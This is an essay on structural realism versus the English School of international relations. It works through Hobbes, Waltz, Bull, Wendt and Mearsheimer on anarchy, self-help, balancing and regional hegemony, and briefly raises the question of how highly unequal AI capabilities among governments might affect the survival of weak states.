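# Structural realism against international society: self-help, the security dilemma and the effect of AI on weak states

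## States without a government above them

Structural realists argue that the main patterns of international politics, such as arms races, alliances and wars between great powers, arise because states have no government above them and some are far more powerful than others. The American political scientist Kenneth Waltz set out the theory in the 1970s, and John Mearsheimer, also an American, later gave it a harsher form. Both hold that a state must protect itself because nobody else has a duty to do so, a condition they call self-help. The best-known opposing view comes from Britain, where Hedley Bull argued in *Society and Anarchy in International Relations* (1966) that states can live under common rules without a common government.

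The dispute matters most to weak states, which cannot win a war against strong ones and, if the realists are right, cannot rely on international rules either. Most weak states have nevertheless survived since 1945. A newer question is whether they would still survive if a few governments had far more capable artificial intelligence than everyone else. The answer depends a good deal on which parts of the older argument are correct.

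### Anarchy, hierarchy and the domestic analogy

In this literature "anarchy" means the absence of a government above states, not disorder. Its opposite is hierarchy, in which some units have authority over others, as a parliament, courts and police have over the people of a country. Within a country, a shopkeeper who is robbed can call the police, who have a duty to come and are usually strong enough to prevail. A government whose neighbour invades can appeal to the United Nations Security Council, but any of the five permanent members can veto action, the UN has no army of its own, and other states decide for themselves whether to send troops.

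Neither anarchy nor hierarchy implies a particular level of violence. Norway and Sweden stand in anarchy towards each other, but hardly anyone in either country expects them to go to war. Civil wars and governments' massacres of their own subjects happen inside hierarchies. Empires mix the two, since an empire's satellites live under something close to hierarchy while the empire itself faces rival empires with nobody above it. So a weak state has one way out of anarchy, which is to obey a stronger state.

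Much of what people believe about anarchy among states comes from thinking about individuals. Without police, neighbours would start to arm themselves, and governments, which have no police above them, also arm themselves. Bull called this kind of reasoning the domestic analogy. *Reflections on the domestic analogy* (1986) quotes his full definition, which extends to states the claim that individuals must "stand in awe of a common power" to live in peace. By this reasoning, a peaceful world would need the institutions of a single country on a universal scale.

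In that full form, the analogy is an argument for world government. Structural realists agree that the lack of a common power makes states insecure, but they do not expect a world government to form, because no state strong enough to matter is likely to hand over its weapons. Bull doubted the inference from individuals to states. Deciding which view is stronger requires examining the argument about individuals from which the analogy starts.

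### Hobbes on people and on rulers

The classic version of this argument is in *Leviathan* (1651), which the English philosopher Thomas Hobbes published after nearly a decade of civil war in England, Scotland and Ireland. Chapter 13 begins by arguing that people are roughly equal. They differ in strength, but not by enough to make anyone safe, since "the weakest has strength enough to kill the strongest", by stealth or by joining with others who face the same danger. Hobbes thinks people are even more equal in mind, because prudence comes from experience, which everyone gains at the same rate. As proof, he adds dryly that almost everybody is content with their own share of wisdom.

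People who are equal in ability are equally hopeful of getting what they want, so when two of them want a thing that only one can have, they become enemies. Anyone who plants a field or builds a house must then expect others to come in numbers and take it, and the new owner faces the same danger from the next comers. Everybody therefore has reason to distrust everybody else (Hobbes's word is "diffidence"), and the most reasonable protection is anticipation, which means mastering others by force or trickery until nobody is strong enough to be a threat. This would hold even if most people were modest in their wants, because a few enjoy conquest for its own sake and carry it further than their safety requires, and people who only defended themselves could not hold out against them for long.

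Hobbes argues that people quarrel out of competition for gain, diffidence (distrust) for safety, and glory for reputation. Structural realists adopted diffidence because it can cause conflict even among people who are neither greedy nor vain. Hobbes also defines war unusually, as a known readiness to fight for as long as there is no assurance to the contrary, just as foul weather is a tendency to rain over many days rather than a shower or two. During such a time nobody farms, builds or trades, since nobody can be sure of keeping the result, and life is "solitary, poor, nasty, brutish, and short".

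His evidence for this is mixed. He says that people who have laws and officers to protect them still travel armed and lock their chests at home, and so accuse mankind by their actions as much as he does by his words. He concedes that the whole world was probably never in such a condition at once. He claims that many peoples in America lived without any government beyond the family, but he was wrong about a good number of them. The Haudenosaunee, for instance, had a confederacy with a standing council. Civil war is better evidence, because there we can see people losing a government they once lived under.

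Chapter 14 describes the way out. By reason, people should seek peace where they have hope of getting it, and should therefore give up their unlimited liberty if others do so too. The condition matters because someone who disarms while others keep their weapons becomes prey, and no one has a duty to do that. Promises are not enough, because, as Hobbes puts it, "nothing is more easily broken than a man's word". People keep their word when they fear the consequences of breaking it, so they need a sovereign strong enough to make everyone afraid of cheating. Where people have set up no such power, or one that is too weak, *Leviathan* allows each of them to rely on their own strength and skill against all the others, which came to be called self-help three centuries later.

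Equal vulnerability thus explains both why people fight and why they accept a sovereign. Conflict starts because nobody is so weak as to give up hope of winning. But even the strongest person has to sleep within reach of the weakest, so even the strongest gains by accepting a sovereign. On this argument, an invulnerable person would have no reason to accept one.

In a short passage on kings, Hobbes says that because no one stands above them, they are always "in the state and posture of gladiators", with weapons pointed and eyes fixed on one another. They keep forts, garrisons and guns on their frontiers and spies in their neighbours' countries. By his definition this is a state of war. Yet he adds that it does not bring the misery that individuals suffer without government, because rulers who stand armed in this way keep up the industry of their subjects, who can farm and trade behind the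 frontier. He does not conclude in this chapter that kings need a ruler above them.

Realists take from this remark the image of rulers as gladiators. Bull's side can take the second half, in which Hobbes, the most famous theorist of the natural condition, says that it is bearable for states. That seems somewhat too cheerful. The Thirty Years War had ended only three years before *Leviathan* came out, and had killed several million people in central Europe, mostly through hunger and disease. Nobody had kept up the industry of those subjects. Hobbes is describing the situation of people whose ruler holds the frontier.

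### How states differ from people

Anarchy is easier on states than on individuals, partly because individuals are physically vulnerable. A person sleeps every night, falls ill and grows old, and almost anyone can kill them at those times. A state can post sentries through the night and replace its generals when they die. It is also much harder to destroy. A single blow may kill a person, but an attacker who wants to end a state usually has to beat an army, take a capital and then hold down a population that may resist for years. That gives the victim time to mobilise, retreat, look for allies or bargain.

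An individual in Hobbes's natural condition cannot wait to find out whether a stranger means harm, because the first blow may be fatal. A government can usually wait a while, which weakens the case for striking first. The danger of anarchy among states therefore varies with how much a surprise attack could achieve, which depends on geography and weapons.

Size matters too. Denmark surrendered within about six hours of the German invasion in April 1940. A country that an army can cross in a day has few of the advantages just listed, and is closer to the sleeping man than Russia or the United States is.

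The other great difference is that states are much less equal than individuals, which does not make things easier for all of them. Iceland has no army and could not destroy the United States by any secret plot. Hobbes thought the weak could kill the strong either by stealth or by joining with others. Weak states mostly can't rely on stealth, but they can still form coalitions. Coalitions did defeat Napoleon's France, which was stronger on land than any one of its enemies, but it took them more than a decade, and members of a coalition are always tempted to let the others do the fighting. A very strong state therefore has little reason to accept a common sovereign, since it can already protect itself well enough and a world government would take away its advantage.

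Nuclear weapons bring back some of the missing equality. North Korea is small and poor, but it could kill a great many people in a far stronger enemy's cities, so that enemy has a reason to be careful that it does not have with Iceland. Only nine states have nuclear weapons, though, so the inequality remains for the other 180 or so.

The differences between states and people make a world sovereign less necessary and less likely than the analogy suggests, but they do not show that weak states are safe. In the original argument, the strong agreed to bargain because the weak could kill them. Most weak states pose no such threat to strong ones, so they have to rely for protection on allies, distance, being too much trouble to take over, or rules that strong states find worth keeping.

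### System and society

Bull and the realists disagree about whether any such rules exist and how much they matter. *The Anarchical Society*, Bull's main book, draws the distinction that most later writers use, and *Hedley Bull, states systems and international societies* (2009) treats it as Bull's sharpest contribution to the theory. States form an *international system* when they are in regular contact and affect one another enough that each must take into account what the others will do. They form an *international society* when they recognize certain common interests and values, regard themselves as bound by common rules, and take part in common institutions such as diplomacy and international law.

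Britain and Qing China were in a system in 1839. They traded heavily, they were about to fight the First Opium War, and each had to guess at the other's next move. But they formed little of a society, because they had no shared view of what an envoy was owed or whose courts could try a foreign sailor. Neither a system nor a society of states needs a government above it, so a society in Bull's sense is still an anarchy, hence the title of his book, *The Anarchical Society*. Hobbes, by contrast, held that people without a common power would have "no society".

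The distinction between following a rule out of obligation and following it out of self-interest is clear in theory but hard to apply. Governments nearly always leave foreign ambassadors unharmed. They may do so because they regard the rule as binding, or because they fear retaliation against their own ambassadors. The conduct looks the same either way, and a good deal of order could arise from self-interest without any state feeling bound. The two views can be told apart only in cases where keeping a rule would seriously harm a state's interests and nobody could punish a breach.

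Structural realists accept that states sign treaties, trade with one another, join organisations and mostly keep their word, but they deny that any of this does what a government does or that a state could safely stake its survival on it. Waltz argued that realism keeps its explanatory power despite the spread of democracy, economic interdependence and international institutions, the three developments that critics most often say have made it obsolete. These changes happen inside states or in the dealings between them. They do not alter the structure, by which Waltz means the lack of a common government together with the distribution of power. Wilson Quarterly's *The Relevance of Realism* summarises his reason, which is that no government can be certain a friendly country will stay friendly as long as nobody stands above states. On this view, a rule protects a weak state for as long as some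 strong state has an interest in upholding the rule.

### Three harms to the weak

When people say that anarchy is deadly for the weak, or might become so, they can mean different things. The mildest is dependence. A dependent state keeps its government, its borders and its seat at the United Nations, but on some matters it does what a stronger state wants. During the Cold War, Finland stayed a democracy with a market economy but took great care not to antagonize the Soviet Union in its foreign policy. Many weak states have lived like this for generations, and some have prospered.

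State death occurs when a state loses control of its foreign policy to another state through conquest, occupation or merger. It can be hard to distinguish from dependence, because a government may defer to another so often that it is unclear who decides. In a clear case, the Soviet Union annexed Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania in 1940, and the three did not act as independent states again for half a century. A state can also die without anyone being killed, as East Germany did when it joined the Federal Republic in October 1990.

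Mass killing is distinct from the death of a state. It may accompany conquest, as it did in Poland after 1939, or happen in a state that nobody has conquered and that survives, as in Rwanda in 1994. We can therefore infer little about how many people die from how often states die alone. Similarly, an argument that AI would leave small countries dependent on large ones does not show that it would destroy them, let alone that their inhabitants would die.

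Weak states and weak people are also different subjects. Luxembourg is a weak state, but its inhabitants are among the richest and safest people in the world. A persecuted minority inside a great power is weak even though the state is strong. Hobbes could move quickly from rulers to subjects because he assumed that a ruler who guards the frontier also guards the people behind it. That is often true, but it was not true in Cambodia, where the Khmer Rouge government caused the deaths of roughly a fifth to a quarter of the population between 1975 and 1979. The killing stopped when Vietnam, a much stronger neighbour, invaded and drove the government out. Vietnam then occupied the country for ten years.

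## Waltz's argument that anarchy forces self-help

When Kenneth Waltz published *Theory of International Politics* in 1979, he thought the common explanations of war were incomplete. Marxists blamed capitalism, many liberals blamed autocratic government, and Hans Morgenthau, the leading American realist of the previous generation, put much of the blame on an inborn desire for power. In *The Origins of War in Neorealist Theory* (1988), Waltz points out that tribes, petty principalities, empires, nations and street gangs have all fought wars, whatever their beliefs or economies. Accounts of particular wars even identify opposite causes. Many historians trace the First World War to two closely matched alliances, and many trace the Second to the failure of other states to form an alliance that could match the Axis.

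Waltz argues that because war has recurred for thousands of years while its apparent causes kept changing, part of the explanation must be something that has stayed the same. He proposes the lack of a government above states. He does not claim that this explains why any particular war broke out, which depends on the people involved and what they were quarrelling about.

### The three parts of a structure

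In chapter 5 of *Theory of International Politics*, Waltz defines the structure of a political system by how its states stand in relation to one another. He leaves out what the states are like and how they get on, including their leaders, constitutions, beliefs, friendships and quarrels, because a theorist who included these could end up using hostility to explain hostility. His definition has three parts.

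The ordering principle is either hierarchy or anarchy, and among states it is anarchy.

The second part is the division of functions. Under a government, different bodies do different jobs and rely on one another. Waltz argues that this part does not apply under anarchy. A state that gave up defence to specialise in banking would have to trust another state to defend it, so nearly every state taxes, legislates, keeps order and guards its own territory. Luxembourg and the United States differ enormously in how well they can do these things, but much less in what they try to do. This similarity is a tendency, not a logical consequence of anarchy. Iceland leaves its defence to allies, and in medieval Europe kings, bishops, free cities and orders of knights had different functions without any effective government over all of them.

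The last part of Waltz's definition of structure is the distribution of capabilities, which in practice means the number of great powers. Although strength is a trait of individual states, Waltz counts its distribution as part of the structure because the number of great powers describes the whole group, just as the number of big firms describes an industry and not any one firm. Since anarchy has lasted and the functions of states have dropped out of the definition, the number of great powers is the only part of the structure that has varied in modern times.

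Waltz compares two crises to show why the number of great powers matters. In 1914 Germany had to follow Austria-Hungary into war, because the collapse of its ally would have left it alone in the middle of Europe. In 1956 Britain and France attacked Egypt over the Suez Canal and expected the United States to tolerate it. The United States instead opposed them and put heavy financial pressure on Britain, which it could do because its own safety hardly depended on either country. Waltz concludes that a world with two great powers is safer than one with several. When there are several, the typical danger is that states will misjudge who will fight whom. Two great powers are more likely to overreact to each other, which he calls the lesser evil because at worst it wastes money and leads to limited wars. But the limited wars of the Cold War included Korea and Vietnam, which killed millions of people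 in weak states.

### Order that nobody designed

Anarchy constrains states, and Waltz explains how by comparing them with firms in a market. Each baker in a town tries only to make a living, but their separate efforts produce a going price for bread that none of them set out to create. A baker who charges double will lose customers, however good his reasons. In the same way, states that each look after themselves create pressures that none of them intended and all of them have to reckon with.

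An economist can work out how a price will move without knowing how each bakery is run. Waltz wants to do the same for international politics, so he sets aside the internal differences between states and asks what pressures their situation puts on them. Explaining how a given government will respond would require a theory of foreign policy, which he does not offer. Much of the later criticism of Waltz concerns this gap between the pressures on states and their responses.

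### From anarchy to self-help

In Chapter 6, Waltz derives the behaviour of states from the structure of the international system. He argues that balance-of-power politics requires only that the order be anarchic and that the units in it wish to survive (p. 121).

Waltz assumes little about what states want beyond survival. Their other aims can range from conquering the world to being left alone. He singles out survival because a state needs it to pursue almost any other aim. He accepts exceptions, such as a state that would rather merge with another than carry on.

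Under anarchy, no one has both the duty and the strength to protect such a state. It must therefore protect itself, with its own forces or through arrangements with others, and it cannot be certain that those arrangements will hold. Any state strong enough to hurt it is a possible danger, whatever that state currently intends, so it has to watch how strong the others are becoming. When another state pulls ahead, the state that has fallen behind has reason to arm or look for allies. The other states respond in the same way for the same reasons, so power tends towards a balance even if none of them intends it.

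Waltz argues that a state of war would exist whether every state lusted after power or wanted only to be safe, so his case for self-help does not depend on states being greedy or aggressive. He means war in something like Hobbes's sense, a constant possibility of fighting.

Self-help also makes states poorer than they would be if each specialised in what it did best and bought the rest from others, as regions of a country do. States limit their specialisation because they fear that a supplier may cut them off, or that a partner that gains more from the trade may use its extra gains against them.

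### Competition and socialisation

Governments often act foolishly, so Waltz needs some reason to expect them to behave as his theory suggests. He finds one in a branch of economics that had faced the same problem. Rendall (2022), in *Realism, reckless states, and natural selection*, traces the idea to economists such as Armen Alchian and Stephen Enke, who were answering evidence that managers do not calculate how to maximise profit. They argued that managers do not need to, because firms that happen to do something profitable survive and grow, others copy them, and profitable habits spread. Enke compared successful entrepreneurs with flies that survive a cold night because they are inside a warm house, not because they are cleverer than the flies dying outside.

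Waltz applies the same argument to states, and calls the first mechanism competition. States that do badly fall behind or suffer, and the others imitate whoever does well. His example is the Prussian general staff, a permanent body of trained officers who planned mobilisation and railway movements in peacetime. After Prussia defeated Austria in 1866 and France in 1870–71, the major continental powers and Japan copied the system. Britain and the United States did not, and Waltz's explanation is that they were outside the immediate arena of competition. This is plausible, because both set up general staffs in the first decade of the twentieth century, when they were more exposed to the other great powers. But a theorist could explain any state's failure to imitate by saying that it was not yet under enough pressure.

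Socialisation, the other mechanism, works through states' dealings with one another. The Bolsheviks came to power in 1917 promising world revolution and despising diplomacy. Leon Trotsky, their first foreign minister, said he would issue some proclamations to the peoples of the world and then shut up shop. Within five years the Soviet government needed trade and partners. Lenin told Georgy Chicherin, who led the Soviet delegation to the Genoa conference of 1922, to avoid big words. Chicherin behaved like an old-fashioned diplomat and signed the Treaty of Rapallo with Germany, the other outcast of the time.

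Waltz reads the Soviet case as a revolutionary state learning that it would endanger itself by refusing to act as other states do. Bull's side can also cite the case, because the Soviets learned, among other things, the common forms of diplomacy. The case shows that outsiders come under pressure to conform, but not whether they do so out of fear, for convenience or because they feel bound by the rules.

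### Why states balance

Waltz contrasts how politicians and states react to a front runner. American politicians competing for a party's presidential nomination oppose one another until somebody looks likely to win, and then most of them hurry to join the winner, which is called bandwagoning. This makes sense for them because losing is not dangerous and the winner has jobs to hand out. A state that helps a stronger one to win, however, may find that nobody is left to protect it from the winner. Waltz therefore expects states to balance, either by building up their own strength or by allying against the strongest side. Secondary states that are free to choose should join the weaker coalition, where they are safer and their help is worth more, provided that coalition is strong enough to have a chance.

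If states wanted power above all, Waltz argues, they would join the stronger side and the result would be a world empire. Instead they repeatedly balance against it, which suggests to him that "in anarchy, security is the highest end" (p. 126). He treats power as a means to that end. Too little may invite an attack, while too much may lead other states to arm and combine against its holder. Later writers call this view defensive realism, which holds that anarchy usually rewards a state for seeking only enough power to be secure. Mearsheimer disagrees and thinks a great power is rarely secure until it dominates its region.

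The condition "if they are free to choose" excludes many states. In *Structural Realism after the Cold War* (2000), Waltz concedes that many have too few resources to balance and little room for manoeuvre, so they "have to jump on the wagon only later to wish they could fall off". He adds that weak and divided states may be unable to combine against a dominant neighbour even under great provocation, as in the Western Hemisphere. His claim about balancing therefore mainly concerns great powers and states that can contribute to a coalition. For a small country next to a large one, self-help may mean giving way early and on the best terms it can get.

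Even states with a choice do not always join the weaker side. Finland and Sweden joined NATO, the strongest alliance in the world, in 2023 and 2024 for protection against Russia after its full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Stephen Walt had already revised the theory to cover such cases in *The Origins of Alliances* (1987), arguing that states balance against threats and not against power alone. The revision fits the facts better, but a threat depends partly on what a state seems to intend, and Waltz had deliberately kept intentions out of the structure.

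### Why good intentions do not help

Waltz uses a bank run to illustrate how structure can produce results that nobody intends. Suppose a hundred people each deposit $100 in a bank, which lends out $8,000 and keeps $2,000 in cash. If nobody panics, everyone's money is safe. If everyone rushes to withdraw, the first twenty people get all their money, and the other eighty must wait for whatever the bank can recover from its loans. Even a depositor who understands this and wishes the bank well should try to get there first if she expects the others to run, because by staying home she would lose her savings without saving the bank.

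Waltz borrows the phrase "tyranny of small decisions" from the economist Alfred Kahn, who used it for large results that nobody would have voted for, produced by many sensible small choices. Kahn's example was the passenger railway to Ithaca, New York, which closed because travellers mostly drove or flew, although many would have paid something to keep the trains for days of bad weather.

A government that sees an arms race making everyone poorer and no safer is in the same position as a depositor in a bank run. It can't stop the race by disarming on its own, and it may be punished for trying. Waltz infers that people can't remove the strong effects of a structure by understanding them or meaning well, and must change the structure instead. Governments largely ended runs on ordinary banks by insuring deposits, but that required a kind of authority that doesn't exist above states.

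But most banks go for years without a run, even where there is no insurance. Each depositor does best by staying calm as long as the others are expected to stay calm too. The same hundred people, with the same money in the same bank, can either run or stay calm, depending on what they expect of one another. If states are in a similar position, a scramble for arms is possible under anarchy but is not the only sensible outcome.

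### Waltz's defence of anarchy

Waltz thinks that setting up a government over states would probably make things worse. A central agency could protect its members only if it were stronger than the strongest of them. The stronger the agency became, the more each state would gain by controlling it, and the more each would fear a rival taking control. The prospect of a world government would therefore encourage states to prepare for a world civil war. Having a government also does not guarantee that a country will avoid mass violence. The deadliest war of the century after Napoleon's defeat was probably the Taiping Rebellion, a civil war in China in which some estimates put the dead at 20 million.

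Waltz also sees advantages in anarchy. States keep their freedom, though he thinks they have to accept insecurity in return. And because any of them may resort to force, governments have a reason to weigh what they might gain against the risk of provoking a war, and to limit their demands. He compares this to wage bargaining, in which the possibility of a strike leads employers and unions to settle most disputes without one.

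Waltz's claim that the possibility of force moderates demands is convincing for states that can hurt each other. A strike threat moderates an employer who needs the workers, but has little effect on one who can easily replace them. When the Soviet Union demanded bases and then full control in Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania in 1939 and 1940, the possibility of force moderated the Baltic states' demands but not the Soviet Union's. Waltz's argument against world government is harder to dismiss, even from a weak state's point of view, because such a state has little reason to welcome a central power that its largest neighbour is likely to capture.

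### Does anarchy predict competition or only permit it?

In *Anarchy is what states make of it* (1992), the political scientist Alexander Wendt argues that anarchy is a permissive cause of war. It makes war possible but does not explain why a particular war happens, just as oxygen is necessary for a house fire but does not explain why one house burned down and the next did not. Wendt notes that Waltz himself had said as much in *Man, the State, and War* (1959), where wars occur because nothing prevents them, and the impulse comes from human nature or the domestic politics of aggressive states. In Waltz's 1979 book, Wendt argues, the logic of anarchy seems to produce competition by itself, and Waltz does not justify this stronger claim.

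Wendt's main evidence is that states act very differently under the same structure. Canada and Cuba are both weak neighbours of the United States, but American military power means different things to them. British missiles worried Americans less than Soviet missiles did. We cannot predict which states will be friends from anarchy and the distribution of power alone, so Wendt thinks Waltz's definition of structure predicts little unless we also know what states believe about one another. These beliefs come from how states have treated each other in the past. Wendt agrees that states were in a self-help system in 1992, but thinks that they created it through their own practices and could in principle change it.

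Other critics turned this into a charge of circular reasoning, which Fiammenghi sets out to answer in *"Anarchy is what states make of it": true in a trivial sense*. According to these critics, Waltz concludes that states are forced to compete only because he tacitly assumes that they are selfish and want to compete. If states had peaceful identities and refused to play power politics, the critics argue, the competition would end.

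This is an unfair reading of Waltz, who assumes only that states want to survive, as peaceful states also do. His better reply is that a peaceful state must still worry about what others may become. Waltz argues that governments usually have trouble because they look far into a future they cannot read clearly, not because they are shortsighted. They see "the long shadow of the future" and prepare for dangers that may prove imaginary. Even if no state is wicked, a small chance that one will turn out to be is enough to make the others prepare.

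Such a small chance produces more competition when a surprise attack could achieve more. Where conquest would take months of visible preparation, a government can keep a modest army and wait. Waltz's two conditions establish self-help in the narrow sense that no one else has a duty to protect a state. To explain rivalry, he must also assume that some states are predatory or may become so before the others could respond. That has often been true, but it varies with weapons, geography and particular governments.

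Waltz could reply that, whatever governments believe, selection will leave only the careful states because those that neglect their security will fail. Rendall doubts that selection is that strict. Very few states die today, as Waltz himself observed, and countries as different as Norway, Niger and North Korea survive. Sweden, Spain, Portugal and the Netherlands all dropped out of great-power competition centuries ago and outlasted some states that stayed in it. If states can survive with such different policies, the system can hardly be selecting for the careful pursuit of security.

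Waltz answered that selection affects states' rank. In an industry with a few giant firms, bankruptcies are rare but fortunes still rise and fall. Similarly, fitter states are more likely to reach the top and stay there. Rendall calls this a good reply but shows that it changes the theory. A state may become and remain a great power through a desire to expand, which need not keep it safe. Bismarck's Prussia took large risks and came to lead Europe, while more cautious states lived quietly and had little influence. By this reasoning, great powers should tend to behave as if they were maximising influence, even though Waltz says they put security first. Rendall adds that voters in democracies often prefer safety, which counteracts this tendency. If he is right, a weak state has little reason to assume that its strong neighbour wants only security.

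### What would count against the theory

Waltz admits in *Theory of International Politics* (p. 124) that the theory's predictions are indeterminate. The theory predicts that balances will tend to form, but not how even or lasting they will be, so hardly any distribution of power could refute it. He also sees that a defender can too easily explain a failure to balance by pointing to domestic politics, which lies outside the theory.

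Waltz responds by looking for hard cases, in which states balance despite strong reasons not to. France and Russia formed an alliance in 1894, although one was a republic and the other an autocracy, and they had fought each other in the Crimean War within living memory. The United States rearmed a few years after 1945, when it had just dismantled the most powerful military machine in the world and plainly wanted to be done with it. These cases are some evidence for his theory, since other considerations would have led us to expect the opposite. But Waltz selected them, and a fair test would also count the times when states faced a threat and did too little.

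Schweller (2004), in *Unanswered Threats*, calls the failure to respond adequately to a threat underbalancing. Some states do not recognise a danger, some decide not to react, and others react in "paltry and imprudent ways". Schweller finds this most likely in fragmented states whose leaders are constrained by domestic politics. Britain and France, for example, responded late to a growing threat in the 1930s. Waltz can reply that they suffered for it, as his theory predicts. But a theory about what happens to states that ignore the pressure to balance does not predict that they will respond to it.

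Waltz more or less accepted this in 2000. He wrote that his theory does not lead one to expect states to balance "always or even usually". He thought that rejecting the theory because bandwagoning turned out to be more common was a mistake, which he called the numerical fallacy. He expected a strong tendency of major states to balance when they have to. But it is hard to know beforehand when they have to, and the claim is empty if we can tell only by seeing whether they did.

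### The reply to those who called realism obsolete

In his 2000 article, Waltz answers critics who thought the peaceful end of the Cold War had made realism obsolete. He distinguishes changes *of* the system, which would make his theory inapplicable, from changes *in* it, which would not. Nuclear weapons were perhaps the greatest change in the means of war in history, but he counts them as a change *in* the system because states still had to look after themselves.

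Waltz treats democracy, trade and institutions the same way. Following the political scientist Christopher Layne, he argues that fear of Germany, rather than a reluctance of democracies to fight each other, kept Britain and France from going to war in 1898 over Fashoda, a disputed outpost on the upper Nile. Britain and Germany were each other's second-best customers before 1914 and still fought a long war. The parts of the Soviet economy depended on one another far more closely than separate countries do, yet the Soviet Union broke up. These examples suggest that peace between democracies can have causes other than democracy, and that economic ties do not guarantee peace. They do not show that democracy and trade have no effect on how often wars happen, and most of his opponents claimed only that they have some effect.

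Waltz found NATO harder to explain. He had expected it to dwindle once the Soviet threat had gone, but it took in new members. He attributed this to the power of the United States, which wanted to keep its grip on European policy, and said that realists had gone wrong by underestimating "America's folly". He wrote that structures "shape and shove" states but do not determine what they do, and that a state without rivals can ignore these pressures for a while. This may well be correct, but it attributes a failed prediction to something outside the theory, which is the kind of explanation he had warned about in 1979.

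Waltz forecast that other states would restore the balance of power, "not today but tomorrow". He argued that a dominant power takes on too many tasks and wears itself out, and that weaker states worry about what it will do next even if it behaves well. He said the theory could not predict when the balance would return, but he named candidates to restore it. He expected China to become a great power almost without trying, and a quarter of a century later it has become one. He warned that expanding NATO would push Russia towards China, and the two have drawn much closer, though not only for that reason. He also expected Japan's reluctance to build nuclear weapons to fade, but Japan has built none. Japan and most of Europe have stayed allied with the United States instead of balancing against it, and several of them moved closer to it as China and Russia became more threatening.

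## Mearsheimer's argument that security requires dominance

Waltz thought that a sensible great power would stop gathering strength once it had enough to be safe. John Mearsheimer of the University of Chicago agrees that great powers mainly want safety but doubts that any of them can tell when they have enough. In *The Tragedy of Great Power Politics* (2001), he concludes that a great power can be truly secure only by dominating its own region, and that great powers will try to do so whenever they see a good chance. This view became known as offensive realism. The tragedy of the title is that governments with no particular wish to hurt anyone still end up threatening each other.

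### Five assumptions, taken together

Mearsheimer assumes that states have no authority above them, that every great power has some ability to attack others, and that no state can be certain what another intends. He also assumes that each state puts its own survival first, and that governments are rational, meaning they think strategically about how to survive. In *Mearsheimer's World*, a long review of the book, Snyder (2002) observes that Waltz would find little to fault in these assumptions.

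None of the five assumptions would cause much trouble alone. If there were a world police force, a threatened state could call it, whatever its neighbours were planning. If weapons were useless for attack, even a malicious neighbour could do no harm. Mearsheimer thinks such a world is impossible, because "for every neck, there are two hands to choke it", as MIT seminar notes on the book quote him. If governments could be certain that they meant each other no harm, they could ignore each other's weapons. A state that did not care about surviving could ignore them too, and an irrational government might be afraid but fail to respond usefully.

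If Mearsheimer's five assumptions hold, a state fears its neighbours because they could hurt it, might some day want to, and nobody would stop them. It has to look after itself, because its allies also put their own survival first and may desert it. The best way to do that is to be stronger than any potential attacker, so it cares more about its share of power than about the absolute amount, and it can increase its share only if another state's shrinks.

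States fear each other mostly because they cannot know each other's intentions. In his Athens lecture *Why Realism Explains Contemporary Geopolitical Developments Better Than Alternative Theories*, Mearsheimer (2026) recalled from his time in Air Force intelligence that American analysts could count Soviet missiles, aircraft and divisions quite accurately but never agreed about what Soviet leaders meant to do with them.

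### Why it is hard to know when to stop

Waltz wrote that sensible statesmen seek an "appropriate" amount of power. Mearsheimer replies, in passages Snyder quotes, that nobody knows how to calculate that amount, and that what is enough today may not be enough in twenty years. In 1860, France had good reason to think it was the leading military power in continental Europe. By 1871, Prussia had beaten it, taken Alsace and part of Lorraine, and united most of the other German states in an empire. A government that expects such surprises will want a large margin of power, and Mearsheimer thinks the margin is large enough only when the state has no rivals nearby.

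In *A Calculus of Power*, Gowan traces this reasoning to Hobbes's view that people may seek more power without being greedy. Mearsheimer adds that a state with a marked lead over its rivals is likely to behave more aggressively than one that faces strong opponents, because it has the same motive and is more able to act on it.

Mearsheimer and Byun (2026), presenting a forthcoming book, define a regional hegemon as a great power that could easily defeat any plausible combination of states in its region in a conventional war, even if outsiders helped them. By this definition, the United States is the only regional hegemon of modern times. The Soviet Union dominated eastern Europe but not the whole continent, because American, British, French and West German forces blocked it.

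### Oceans, nuclear weapons and the whole world

Mearsheimer thinks global hegemony has been out of reach, mainly because of what he calls the stopping power of water. An army that marches across a land frontier can bring up supplies and reinforcements behind it, but one that comes by sea has to cross in slow, crowded ships and land a part at a time on a defended shore. The Allied landing in Normandy in 1944 succeeded, but the Allies had a base just across the Channel and command of the air, and most of the German army was fighting the Soviet Union.

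Snyder finds the evidence for this thin. Japan landed large armies on the Asian mainland several times, which Mearsheimer explains by the weakness of Russia and China. Snyder asks whether armies are then stopped by the water or by the strength of whoever holds the other shore. The history of European empires suggests that it is largely the defenders' strength. Oceans have protected great powers from one another much better than they have protected weak peoples from great powers. Britain conquered India from the sea, and Spain conquered Mexico and Peru.

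Nuclear weapons are the other obstacle. Mearsheimer allows that a state could dominate the world if it had "clear-cut nuclear superiority", the ability to devastate its rivals without fear of retaliation, but he considers this very unlikely. He thinks nuclear weapons are less of an obstacle to dominating a region. Mearsheimer and Byun argued that China could dominate East Asia even if Japan and both Koreas had nuclear weapons, because these weapons are useful for little besides deterrence. But deterrence is most of what a weak state such as North Korea wants, whether or not China counts as a hegemon.

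In Mearsheimer's account, a regional hegemon still has to fear a hegemon in another region. A great power with rivals nearby has to keep most of its forces at home. Without such rivals, it is "free to roam" and might arm or occupy a country close to the first hegemon. Mearsheimer's usual example is the Soviet decision to put nuclear missiles in Cuba in 1962. The Soviet Union could not follow this up because its forces were committed in Europe. If it had had no enemies there, it might have been harder to dislodge from Cuba.

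Many realists do not accept this. Byun described a workshop in Washington in January 2024 at which fourteen realist specialists considered how dangerous a second regional hegemon would be to the United States. Only he and Mearsheimer thought it would be very threatening. In 2026, a member of their audience asked why, if water makes invasion as hard as the 2001 book says, a state that dominates its own hemisphere should worry about one that dominates another. If Mearsheimer is right that it should worry, even regional hegemony does not provide enough security, and the only fully safe position is global hegemony, which he thinks no state can achieve.

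### The United States and its neighbours

In 1783 the United States was thirteen former colonies, with most of its people near the Atlantic coast, British territory to the north, and Spanish territory to the south and west. Over the next seventy years it bought Louisiana from France, tried and failed to take Canada, acquired Florida from Spain, annexed Texas, divided Oregon with Britain, and took about half of what had been Mexico. It drove Native American nations off most of their land and killed many of those who resisted. Immigrants came to work on the farms and later in the factories, and the population grew from about 5 million in 1800 to 76 million in 1900. Mearsheimer regards population and wealth as the two building blocks of military power.

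By Mearsheimer's account, Britain wanted to prevent the United States from dominating the continent but had no strong ally there. The last good opportunity was the American Civil War, since a Confederate victory would have left two rival powers to guard against each other across a land border, but Britain stayed out. France took advantage of the war to install an emperor in Mexico, then withdrew its army once the United States had reunited and Prussia had become a more urgent worry. In 1895 the American secretary of state, Richard Olney, told Britain that the United States was "practically sovereign on this continent".

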